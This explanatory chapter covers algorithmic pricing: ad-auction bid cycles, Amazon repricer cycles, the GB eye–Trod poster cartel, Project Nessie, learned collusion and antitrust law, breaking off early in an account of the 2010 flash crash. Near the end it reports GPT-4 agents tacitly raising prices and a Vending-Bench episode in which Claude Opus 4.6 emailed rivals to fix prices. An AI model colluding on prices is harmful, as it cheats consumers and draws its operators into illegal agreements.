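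The group also predicted that sellers would compete to reprice faster. A seller that repriced more often than its rivals earned substantially more, because it undercut them more often than they undercut it. Kephart and colleagues imagined Amazon requesting a million book prices a day from a price-comparison site, Barnes & Noble responding with a million an hour, and Borders with a million every ten minutes, until the site collapsed under requests from programs that never bought anything. They noted that Books.com already looked up its rivals' prices whenever a customer asked about a book, then charged slightly less. If a rival did the same, they wrote, each shop would have to check the other's price before quoting its own, which could start an endless loop.

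The simulated programs had complete information about the buyers, which real ones rarely have. The myoptimal rule needs this information to calculate when undercutting stops being profitable. On real platforms, people usually choose where undercutting stops by entering a limit.

### Bidding wars for search advertising

The first well-recorded cycles between commercial bots were in advertising auctions. These cycles ran in the opposite direction from undercutting and resets, with bids rising a cent at a time and then collapsing.

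In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo!, began to auction the advertising spaces beside search results. Each advertiser bid a price per click for a search term. The highest bidder got the top position, the next highest got the second, and each paid its own bid for every click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time.

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) gives an example with two positions and three advertisers. The top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. The third never bids more than $2.00, so the second can secure a position by bidding $2.01. The first then needs to bid only $2.02 for the top position, the second takes it back with $2.03, and so on.

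The second advertiser's hourly profit determines where the bidding stops. It can always go back to the lower position at $2.01, so the choice is between:

top position at bid *b*: 200 × (4 − *b*)

second position at $2.01: 100 × (4 − 2.01) = $199

The second advertiser would earn $200 an hour from the top position at a bid of $3.00, slightly more than the $199 it would earn from the second position, but only $198 at $3.01. The two advertisers take turns bidding, and the first is the one that reaches $3.00. The second would have to bid $3.01 to beat it, so it drops back to $2.01 instead. The first then no longer needs to pay $3.00 and drops to $2.02, and the next climb begins. The first advertiser never gives up earlier, because the top position still earns it $1,400 an hour at $3.00, compared with $799 in the second position.

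Each climb takes a hundred bids, and the advertiser who values clicks at $10 is at the top for only half of them. When the other advertiser is at the top, the two together get $1,800 worth of clicks an hour instead of $2,400. The search engine also loses, since both bids average about $2.50 over the climb, which brings in about $750 an hour.

People could have done this by hand, but Overture offered an "autobid" program. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best position within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever it could keep the same position for less. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, obtained every bid on 1,000 leading search terms from June 2002 to June 2003. When two advertisers used such programs, their bids formed a sawtooth pattern, climbing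 slowly and then dropping suddenly. For one term, the researchers plotted the top bids at fifteen-minute intervals over fourteen hours on 18 July 2002, and then for a week, and the pattern kept repeating. They found it for most terms and at most times.

To estimate what the cycling had cost Overture, the researchers calculated what it would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. In that auction, each advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others, so it has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. The researchers took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as the value of a click. On popular terms, with at least ten bidders on average, revenue would have been 7 to 9 percent higher, depending on how they weighted the terms. Across all terms, it would have been 24 to 34 percent lower.

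The researchers considered the popular terms more relevant because the number of bidders on valuable terms was growing. They also described all the estimates as lower bounds, since an advertiser may value a click at more than it ever bids. That gap is probably widest for terms with few bidders, where nobody has to bid high. The evidence that cycling cost Overture money is therefore fairly good for terms with many bidders and inconclusive for the rest.

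### Did second-price rules end the cycling?

Google introduced a different payment rule in February 2002, and Overture later adopted it too. Under this second-price rule, an advertiser pays a cent more than the next bid below its own. In the example, the three advertisers can bid $10, $4 and $2. The first pays $4.01 a click and the second $2.01, and neither can gain by changing its bid, so a program that lowers bids to save money is no longer useful. The search engine earns about $1,000 an hour, a third more than during the bidding war.

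The new rule removed the reason for the original sawtooth, but advertisers continued to swap positions. From 23 March to 4 April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes. Across the terms, an advertiser stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes on each site. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser repeatedly took first place and lost it by the next check. The researchers thought that a fast program was competing with a slower one, or with a person.

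The 14-minute median overstates how often the top position usually changed, because terms with frequent changes contribute far more spells to the median than terms with few. On Yahoo!, seven of the ten terms had a median of at least 90 minutes, and the travel agency Travelocity held the top position for "car rent" throughout. The researchers could see the rankings but not the bids, so they could not confirm that the changes were cycles.

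Zhang and Feng studied actual bids from a second-price auction for one search term on the Chinese search engine Baidu between April and July 2009. They compared these with a year of bids for one term on Yahoo! in 2002, when advertisers still paid their own bids. The researchers used a statistical model that sorts bids into a rising and a collapsing phase, and found cycles on both sites. A typical cycle lasted about 29 hours on Yahoo! and about 8 hours on Baidu.

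Bids can cycle even when advertisers don't pay their own bids. Zhang and Feng explain this by a tactic called bid jamming. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 and another bids $3. If the lower bidder goes up to $4, it keeps the second position and pays no more than before, but its rival's price rises by a dollar. The lower bidder can keep raising its bid until it is a cent below the rival's. If the top position is now too expensive for the rival, the rival drops to the minimum bid, and bids start rising again from there.

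In their model this happens only when a click is worth a similar amount to both advertisers. An advertiser who values clicks much more than its competitor bids high and keeps the top position, paying the price set by the competitor's jamming. The model also predicts less cycling when the two positions attract similar numbers of clicks, because the top position is then less of an advantage. It assumes that advertisers will raise a rival's costs whenever they can do so for free. Many probably do, especially if the rival has a daily budget that might run out.

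Two search terms are a small sample, and it is unclear how much of this bidding was done by software. Zhang and Feng looked for the regular intervals at which bidding software usually checks a term and did not find them, although they could not rule out its use. The Overture records are better evidence of bots reacting to bots, but the Baidu bids suggest that second-price rules may not have eliminated cycling everywhere.

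### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

The most detailed retail evidence is in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of Amazon Marketplace by the economist Leon Musolff. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Musolff used data from a company that sells repricing software, including about 1.33 billion price notices that the company received from Amazon between August 2018 and March 2020, covering some 860,000 products. The repricing programs acted on the information in these notices, and the data also included the rules that the company's customers had chosen for them.

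Most repricers offer a seller one of two rules. Both undercut the cheapest serious rival until they reach the seller's minimum price. An undercutting rule then stays at that minimum, while a resetting rule raises the price to the seller's maximum.

Firms that started using repricing tools lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Most of these firms began with plain undercutting. This worked well against sellers who rarely changed their prices, because the repricer could find the highest price that still won the Buy Box. Profits jumped when a seller switched the software on, but returned to their old level after about six weeks.

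Resetting had the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. A fall of 9.67 percent followed by a rise of 11.4 percent would bring a $100 price back to $100.63. The two figures come from different sets of products, so this calculation shows only that the effects are similar in size.

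Sellers choose when to start resetting, and they may do it just when a price war is about to end anyway. An accident in the company's system helped with this problem. When the system was overloaded, it queued price changes and never carried out some of the scheduled resets. Whether a reset went ahead depended mainly on how busy the system was with unrelated products, so Musolff could compare days when a planned reset took place with days when it did not, for 831 products. On reset days the seller's own price was 7.7 percent higher, competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher on average, and the Buy Box price was 1.9 percent higher. These effects were measured over about a day, so it is not surprising that they are much smaller than the eventual 11.4 percent. They are good evidence that rivals follow a reset, which the whole cycle depends on.

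One product in the data, a running shoe, went through this cycle as Amazon and another seller competed for the Buy Box. Amazon won the Buy Box when prices were equal, so it only had to match the other seller's price, while the other seller had to undercut Amazon's. One seller's program took about four minutes to react and the other's just over three. At the bottom of each cycle, Amazon raised its price first and the other seller soon followed. A full cycle took 1 hour and 40 minutes on average, and the two sellers got roughly equal shares of the Buy Box.

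The price moved by only ten cents in each cycle, which would hardly matter to a shopper. The average price is more troubling, because at that price the independent seller made $34.21 on each pair, a margin of 35 percent, even though Amazon was selling the same shoe. Standard theory predicts a margin close to zero.

Other cycles were slower and larger. Many lasted a day and typically swung by about a quarter of the average price, compared with 11 percent for the rest. Sellers reset these daily cycles almost entirely between 1 and 9 in the morning, Chicago time, and mostly around 4. A seller that resets loses sales while its price is far above its rival's, and it loses the fewest in the middle of the night, when few customers are awake. Repricing companies knew this. RepricerExpress, whose software was behind the one-penny sale, advertised an overnight pause with a reset to the maximum price,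 and said that this could help to raise prices "across all competition".

### How delegated rules change the cycle

The economists Maskin and Tirole worked out the standard mathematical model of Edgeworth cycles in 1988. Two firms sell the same product and take turns setting a price. Each chooses the best response to the other's latest price, taking later profits into account. They undercut each other until one drops its price straight to cost. Both then want the price to go up, but the first firm to raise its price loses its customers to the other. In what economists call a war of attrition, each firm raises its price only with some probability on each turn, hoping the other will go first.

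A seller on Amazon cannot easily follow such a strategy with repricing software. Sellers can set the size of the undercut, a minimum price and a maximum price, but they usually can't tell the program to jump down to cost or to reset with a probability of one in five. Musolff therefore modelled sellers who choose only those three settings and leave the rest to the software. He called their strategies delegated strategies.

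In his example, the product costs nothing to make, and at a price of *p* customers buy 20 − *p* units per turn from the cheaper seller. A single seller with no competitors would charge 10 and earn 100. One seller undercuts by 1 with no effective floor. The other also undercuts by 1, but it resets to 16 instead of going down to 4. These are the settings from which neither seller would gain by changing its own. Played out turn by turn, they give the following cycle:

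| Turn | Seller who moves | New price | Price customers pay | Profit | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resetter | 16 | 5 | 75 | Undercutter |
| 2 | Undercutter | 15 | 15 | 75 | Undercutter |
| 3 | Resetter | 14 | 14 | 84 | Resetter |
| 4 | Undercutter | 13 | 13 | 91 | Undercutter |
| 5 | Resetter | 12 | 12 | 96 | Resetter |
| 6 | Undercutter | 11 | 11 | 99 | Undercutter |
| 7 | Resetter | 10 | 10 | 100 | Resetter |
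| 8 | Undercutter | 9 | 9 | 99 | Undercutter |
| 9 | Resetter | 8 | 8 | 96 | Resetter |
| 10 | Undercutter | 7 | 7 | 91 | Undercutter |
| 11 | Resetter | 6 | 6 | 84 | Resetter |
| 12 | Undercutter | 5 | 5 | 75 | Undercutter |

The two sellers together earn 1,065 in twelve turns, or about 89 per turn, which is close to the 100 a monopolist would earn. In a Maskin–Tirole cycle for the same market, they would earn about 50. They earn more here because the price never falls to cost and the same seller always resets, so neither has to wait for the other to raise the price.

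As the price falls from 15 to 5, it averages 10, the monopoly price. For almost half the cycle customers pay more than 10, and a lower price during those turns would be better for them and more profitable for the sellers. Over the whole cycle, customers do little better than they would with no competition, although the undercutting looks like fierce competition to anyone who watches for only a few turns, and the price at turn 12 is low.

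The seller who resets earns 460 over the cycle, compared with 605 for the undercutter. It would earn even less by undercutting too, because two undercutters would drive the price down to cost and keep it there. Two resetters would also end up at cost, because each would gain by setting slightly lower limits than the other, and the software gives neither a way to punish this. A cycle therefore needs one seller of each kind. Undercutters became common in 2016, when Amazon began giving sellers a free repricing tool that undercuts.

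Musolff also modelled how sellers would change their rules over time. At first undercutting is profitable because most rivals have fixed prices. As more sellers adopt it, undercutters compete with each other more often and prices fall. Resetting then becomes attractive, and prices rise again, to a level that can be well above the original. The low prices that follow the arrival of repricing software may therefore be temporary. This prediction comes from a model with two sellers per product, whereas the typical product in the data had eight offers, though many were too expensive to matter. The model also assumes that the set of rules available to sellers stays the same.

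The increase in price cycles has been modest so far. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes cycling as still relatively rare, even in a sample where every product had at least one seller with a repricing tool. In a separate set of price histories for 10,000 best-selling products, more products went through cycles in the years after Amazon introduced instant price notices in September 2013. That measure counts a product if it had even one cycle during the year, so most products may still not have been cycling most of the time.

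## How pricing bots keep prices high

The running-shoe seller in Musolff's data kept a high margin while competing with Amazon, and nothing suggests that the two ever discussed prices. Other sellers have agreed on a high price and used software to maintain it. Such an agreement is illegal in most countries, while a high price that nobody agreed to usually is not. Shoppers can't tell from the price whether sellers agreed on it, and a competition authority usually needs the sellers' emails and software settings to find out.

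Pricing bots can keep prices high with or without an agreement. Ordinary repricing bots can raise prices in response to each other's increases, and bots that learn by trial and error can learn that a price cut leads to retaliation. Language-model agents can arrive at a high price through reasoning or propose one to a rival by email.

### Poster sellers who agreed

The best-documented case involves GB eye, a Sheffield company that made film, music and football posters and sold them wholesale to Trod, an online retailer in Birmingham. In 2010 GB eye also began selling on Amazon's UK site, where it often undercut Trod, and Trod complained. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later obtained the two firms' emails and interviewed GB eye's staff, and its decision describes in unusual detail how the bots were set up (CMA, 2016).

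At first GB eye agreed to stop cutting some of its prices. Its orders fell from 416 one Monday to 231 the next, so it wanted something in return. By 24 March 2011 GB eye and Trod had agreed not to undercut each other on posters and frames unless a third seller was cheaper. A GB eye employee told a colleague to raise the large posters to £3.94, or to 25p below the cheapest seller other than Trod, and to match Trod wherever Trod was lower.

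GB eye tried this by hand on 30 products. But its goods had about 16,000 listings on the site, and Trod's boss had mentioned that he used repricing software, so GB eye bought some too. The two firms used different products and configured them differently:

- GB eye's repricer normally undercut the cheapest competitor by 25p, down to a minimum price. An exception called "rule 55" made it match the cheapest seller instead if that seller was on a list, and GB eye put Trod's Amazon seller number on the list.
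- Trod's repricer updated prices every fifteen minutes according to "compete rules", such as undercutting by a set percentage. It also had an "ignore list" of sellers to whom those rules did not apply, and Trod put GB eye on it.

If Trod charged £3.99 and no other seller was cheaper, GB eye also charged £3.99. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could undercut Trod by charging £3.50 without breaking the agreement.

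Two pricing programs can keep a price high if one ignores its rival and the other matches it. Trod's program ignored GB eye, so when no one else was selling a product, it had no price to undercut. In February 2012 an employee of Trod's software provider restored GB eye to the ignore list and reported that the first product he checked "went with max price". GB eye's program would then have matched that maximum. If both firms had used ordinary undercutting, the same two programs would have driven the price down to a floor.

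GB eye's software went live on 14 April 2011, and that afternoon the employee in charge told his colleagues that its prices now equalled Trod's on 99 percent of listings. But keeping them equal took constant attention. On the first day of the agreement, Trod's software had failed to save GB eye on the ignore list, so Trod kept undercutting it. GB eye's employee lowered about five prices to see whether Trod's program would still react, and it did. Later that April, GB eye's own software raised some prices to their ceiling instead of matching Trod's.

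Differences in speed also caused trouble. In September 2012 Trod complained of being undercut, and GB eye's employee suspected that his repricer was responding to other sellers faster than Trod's, which caught up afterwards. A few days later Trod's boss wrote that GB eye's software was presumably broken and that he "had to remove you from ignore list" until it was repaired.

Neither firm could tell a fault in the other's software from cheating without asking, and the resulting emails gave investigators a record of the agreement over four years. The emails also contain the threat that kept the agreement in place. In April 2011, Trod's boss told GB eye's directors that he would take their company off the ignore list and go back to selling its posters at a loss. People made the agreement, threatened each other over it and repaired it when it broke down, while the bots monitored and matched prices.

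GB eye reported the cartel in July 2015 and received immunity. The CMA announced that it had fined Trod, by then insolvent, £163,371. Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, agreed not to run any UK company for five years, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016).

A related American case, which reached court earlier, involved David Topkins, who worked for a California seller of posters and framed art. PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing* identifies the seller as Art.com. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), Topkins admitted that he and other sellers had discussed prices and agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms for certain posters on Amazon. The arrangement lasted from about September 2013 to January 2014. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the sellers used commercially available repricing software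 that followed rules they set themselves.

The plea agreement put the sales involved at $575,000. Sentencing guidelines set the fine at 1 to 5 percent of that, but no less than $20,000, and prosecutors recommended the minimum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* called the case the antitrust division's first prosecution involving an online marketplace. Trod also pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing poster prices over the same months.

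Neither case required any new law. The sellers had agreed on prices, and the software was only their way of carrying out the agreement.

### Rules that follow a rival upwards

Even without an agreement, a program that copies its rival's price can do what GB eye's program did. In *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, Schwartz (2026) calls a program gullible if it can react to competitors but can't detect when a lower price would earn more. He points out that the free repricers Amazon and Walmart give their sellers mostly set prices by comparison with competitors.

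A small example shows the danger. Suppose a product costs two sellers $5, and at a price of *p* dollars customers buy 20 − *p* units a day, split equally when the prices are the same. The second seller's program always matches the first seller's price. The first seller earns:

at $10.00: ½ × (20 − 10.00) × (10.00 − 5) = $25.00

at $12.50: ½ × (20 − 12.50) × (12.50 − 5) = $28.13

The best price for the first seller is $12.50, which is also what a monopolist would charge. Cutting the price wins no customers from the second seller, because its program matches the cut almost immediately. The first seller can find the $12.50 price without knowing any of this, by trying different prices and keeping the most profitable one. Schwartz argues that even a basic learning program would find it. He cites research by Wang and colleagues in which a learning program competing against a simple rule reached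 higher prices than two learning programs competing against each other.

Two programs that respond uncritically to each other's prices can also drive both prices up, as happened with the sellers of *The Making of a Fly*. Schwartz suggests that shoppers would have been worse off if those sellers had set price ceilings, because the prices would have stopped at a high but believable level and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Neither program would have lowered its price from there, since neither could detect that a lower price would be more profitable.

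This argument is strongest for programs that match a rival's price. If the second seller's program undercuts by a cent and all customers buy from the cheapest seller, the first seller sells nothing at $12.50 and has to cut its price. Raising the price can still be profitable if some customers are loyal, or if the first seller soon gets its turn to undercut, as in Musolff's price cycles. Schwartz acknowledges that matching and undercutting may increase competition, depending on how rivals respond, and that the combined effect of gullible programs on prices is hard to determine.

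### Project Nessie

In a 2023 lawsuit covering many of Amazon's practices, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses the company of deliberately exploiting such programs with a pricing tool known internally as Project Nessie. According to the complaint, as reported by Insurance Journal (2023), Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other online shops tracked its prices. The tool then predicted, for each product, whether the shop with the lowest price would follow an increase by Amazon. If that was likely, the tool raised Amazon's price, and if the other shop followed, the higher price stayed. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechSpot, the tool restored the earlier price if competitors such as Target did not follow.

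The FTC says that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, which Courthouse News dates to 2016 through 2018. The FTC also alleges that Amazon repeatedly turned Nessie off when public attention was high and back on afterwards, until Amazon paused it in 2019.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. In Search Engine Land's *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*, Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle said Nessie was meant to stop the company's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. He said it had run on some products for a few years but had not worked as intended, and that Amazon had scrapped it several years earlier.

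The mechanism Amazon describes is plausible. When two programs match each other's prices exactly, the price stays the same until something else changes it. Suppose Amazon and another shop both normally charge $30 for a product, and the other shop holds a weekend sale at $20. Amazon's program matches the $20. When the sale ends, the other shop's program matches Amazon's price, so both stay at $20. To get back to $30, one of them has to raise its price first, and a tool that predicts whether the other will follow would solve the problem.

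But the same tool could then raise the price from $30 to $35. The two accounts describe much the same mechanism but differ over the price at which it started. The FTC alleges that Amazon raised prices on products it was already selling at a profit, and that the tool had no other purpose. Amazon's internal records of prices and costs before each increase would do much to settle whether those products were already profitable. The $1 billion figure is the FTC's allegation, and no court has yet ruled on it.

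In September 2024 the court refused to dismiss the Nessie claim. The trial is due to start in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*), and on 9 October 2026 the judge declined to postpone it. A week later Amazon asked the court to remove the Nessie claim from the case (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November the two sides were still opposing each other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*).

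### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

The FTC describes Nessie as the work of people who set out to raise prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two programs could raise prices when their only instruction was to earn as much as possible.

They used a simple method called Q-learning. Each program could choose among fifteen prices and could remember the last price that each seller had charged. There were therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each of the fifteen prices in each situation. After every round it updated one entry:

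new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. At first the programs mostly picked prices at random, but over time they more often chose the price with the highest estimate.

In the main version, each unit cost 1 to supply. At the competitive price of about 1.47, where neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price, each would earn about 0.223 per round. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, each would earn about 0.337. The programs typically earned the competitive profit plus 70 to 90 percent of the difference. In the researchers' representative setup, that share fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

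High prices alone could mean that the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, though nobody had programmed it to retaliate, and both prices then climbed back over the next several rounds. A seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.66 earns about 0.41 in that round, or 0.07 more than before. But every following round at the competitive price costs it 0.11 compared with staying at the monopoly price, so even one round of retaliation makes the cut unprofitable.

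With medium settings, though, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to learn to collude and settle into stable behaviour, or 32 years at one price change every twenty minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would have to guess how its rivals' programs behave. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that learned collusion consistently broke down when programs met rivals they had not trained with. Real markets also have changing costs, new products and sellers who come and go. Schwartz cites several reviews which conclude that programs can learn to collude in principle, but much less quickly and easily than legal writers often assume.

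Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public database. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the stations' prices from around 2017, when pricing software that learns became widely available in Germany. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if several of these shifts happened at about the same time.

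In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by 9 percent on average at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but did not rise at adopting stations without any. This suggests that the software did more than estimate demand better, since better estimates would also have helped stations without competitors. Where only two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, roughly as expected if the programs had to learn.

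A station might adopt software just when its market is changing for other reasons. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, which local conditions affect much less. They could not see the software's rules, so they could not rule out that two stations had bought the same product, or that a learning program was facing a rival whose pricing was easy to exploit. The study is good evidence that software can raise prices when competitors all use it, but weaker evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

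### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that pricing programs can keep prices high without retaliation, so it would not be enough for regulators to inspect the programs for retaliation and ban it.

In the model, one seller uses a "no-regret" learning program, a standard kind that guarantees the seller will earn, in the long run, almost as much as it would have from the best single fixed price. The second seller then chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that program, and may choose one that does not respond to the first seller's prices.

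Suppose that the product costs nothing to supply, that one customer a day will pay up to $10, and that the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller flips a coin every day and charges $10 on heads and $5 on tails. The learning program has two sensible choices:

- At $9.99 it wins on heads only, and earns about $5.00 a day on average.
- At $4.99 it wins every day and earns $4.99.

The program therefore settles at $9.99. The customer pays $9.99 on half the days and $5 on the others, or about $7.50 on average, although competition should have brought the price close to zero. The second seller earns an average of $2.50 a day. It could take every sale for a while by charging $9.98, but the program would learn to undercut that, and the price would start to fall.

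Neither program contains a threat. The second seller's coin doesn't react to anything, and the learning program only responds to prices as any sensible seller would. The researchers proved that prices well above the competitive level arise with any no-regret program, as long as the second seller does at least as well as it would by choosing prices at random. The result is theoretical and assumes that the second seller can commit to a policy long enough for the first to learn from it. But it means that a regulator could inspect both programs and find nothing that resembles collusion, even though prices are high.

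### Language models that reason or talk their way to high prices

Language-model agents need far fewer than 850,000 rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents based on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in a market very similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its instructions, the recent history of prices and sales, and the plans and observations it had written in the previous round. It then set a price and wrote new notes for the next round. It could not communicate with its rival, and its instructions did not mention collusion.

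The researchers ran the two-seller market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In both sets, they told the agent to focus on long-run profit. In the first, they also warned it not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while in the second they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but they were higher with the first, where profits came close to those of a monopoly.

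Agents with the first set of instructions wrote more often in their notes about avoiding a price war, which may help explain their higher prices. Such notes don't necessarily show what determined the price, but further experiments also suggested that concern about price wars contributed. A shopkeeper could easily write either set of instructions without thinking of collusion, and might never find out that the wording had raised the price.

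The experiment was limited to a small, stable market, and both sellers in the main runs used the same model. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models could be better at finding high prices or at detecting when a price cut would be profitable.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, agents can also email each other. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, competing with other agents' machines at the same location. The agents order stock, set prices, and can exchange goods and money with each other. Their instructions tell them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance at the end of the year.

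*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its three competitors and proposed common prices: $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. All three agreed, and when they raised their prices, the agent noted that its coordination had worked. No person had suggested price fixing, though the instruction to do "whatever it takes" did not rule it out.

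This is a single episode from a simulation, so it doesn't show how often agents would do the same or how long such a deal would last. It resembles the poster sellers' case more than any of the experiments with learning programs, because the agents made an explicit offer, accepted it in writing and carried it out.

### What the law reaches when nobody agreed

The Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, applies only when there is an agreement, which Topkins and Trod had clearly made. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so US courts treat it as lawful. One practical reason is that a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

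Firms can make an agreement through a shared software provider, in which case it matters what each firm knew. Schwartz describes *Eturas*, a European case about Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same online booking system. A message in the system announced a restriction on prices. In 2016, the EU's highest court held that the restriction alone did not prove that an agency had joined in. Proof required showing that the agency knew of the message, or other evidence that it had gone along with the restriction.

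The FTC can go further than the Sherman Act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. It used Section 5 to challenge Project Nessie, where it alleges no agreement between Amazon and the shops that followed its prices. A law firm quoted by Schwartz called the 2024 ruling the first by a federal court in over forty years to uphold such a claim on Section 5 alone. But appeal courts in the 1980s wanted more than parallel prices, such as an intent to harm competition or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The FTC says it has evidence of intent at Amazon. It would have a much harder time against two small shops that switched on a free repricer to save work.

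Schwartz therefore proposes treating careless pricing as negligence. A firm that uses a program to follow its competitors' prices would have a duty to make sure the program is not unreasonably prone to follow them to inflated levels. Some scholars similarly want software makers to be liable for weak security. Under this rule, nobody would have to prove intent on the part of the seller or its software. Schwartz argues that even a modest check on whether a lower price would earn more makes collusion much less likely. However, it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable for a shop with thousands of products and no economist, especially when the marketplace supplied the program.

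The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a 2024 Senate bill, takes a narrower approach. Courts would presume that competitors had agreed to fix prices if they shared confidential information through a pricing algorithm. Schwartz notes that this would not affect repricers on sites such as Amazon, because the prices they use are public.

New York and California have since passed laws against this. New York's, signed in October 2025, applies only to housing. It forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers the whole economy. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and coercing anyone into adopting the price that one recommends. The law defines such an algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies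 on competitors' data to influence prices. It also makes it easier to sue, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

California's definition is probably broad enough to include a subscription repricer that uses public prices. But using one is illegal only if there is conspiracy or coercion, so two sellers who independently choose the same repricer would normally be within the law, however high their prices go. The same seems true of two shops whose language-model agents each decide that a price war is not worth starting. If the agents make a deal by email, as agents did in Vending-Bench Arena, there is a written agreement, but a court would have to decide whether it binds owners who never read it.

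## The 2010 flash crash and the sudden loss of buyers and sellers

The pricing bots described so far nearly always kept their goods on sale, however strange the price. On financial exchanges, most offers to buy and sell also come from bots, which can withdraw them within a fraction of a second. On 6 May 2010, many bots did this at about the same time, and for a few minutes shares in some large American companies sold for a cent each.

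An exchange keeps an order book, a list of all the waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Anyone who wants to trade immediately takes the best waiting offer, then the next best, and so on. Traders called market makers post offers on both sides, for example to buy a share at $39.98 and sell at $40.00, and earn the difference. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. It depends on the waiting offers, which their owners can usually cancel at any time.

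The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. The E-mini trades only on one exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago.

### 6 May, minute by minute

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The staffs could see which accounts had traded. All times below are New York time.

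Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day. By 2:00 pm the S&P 500 was down 1.78 percent, according to an early presentation by the SEC and CFTC (2010). Waiting offers to buy E-mini futures had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion before 2:32 pm.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its large shareholdings against a fall in prices. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in about twenty minutes. In a similar sale before this, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

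Between 2:32 and 2:41, some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold what they buy only briefly. Together they accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Other firms bought E-minis while selling shares, or funds that track the index, which spread the selling to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, so they were competing with the fund's program for buyers. The price fell by about 3 percent. Over the same period, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume.

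Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, with few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their combined holding grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 percent. By the end, waiting offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

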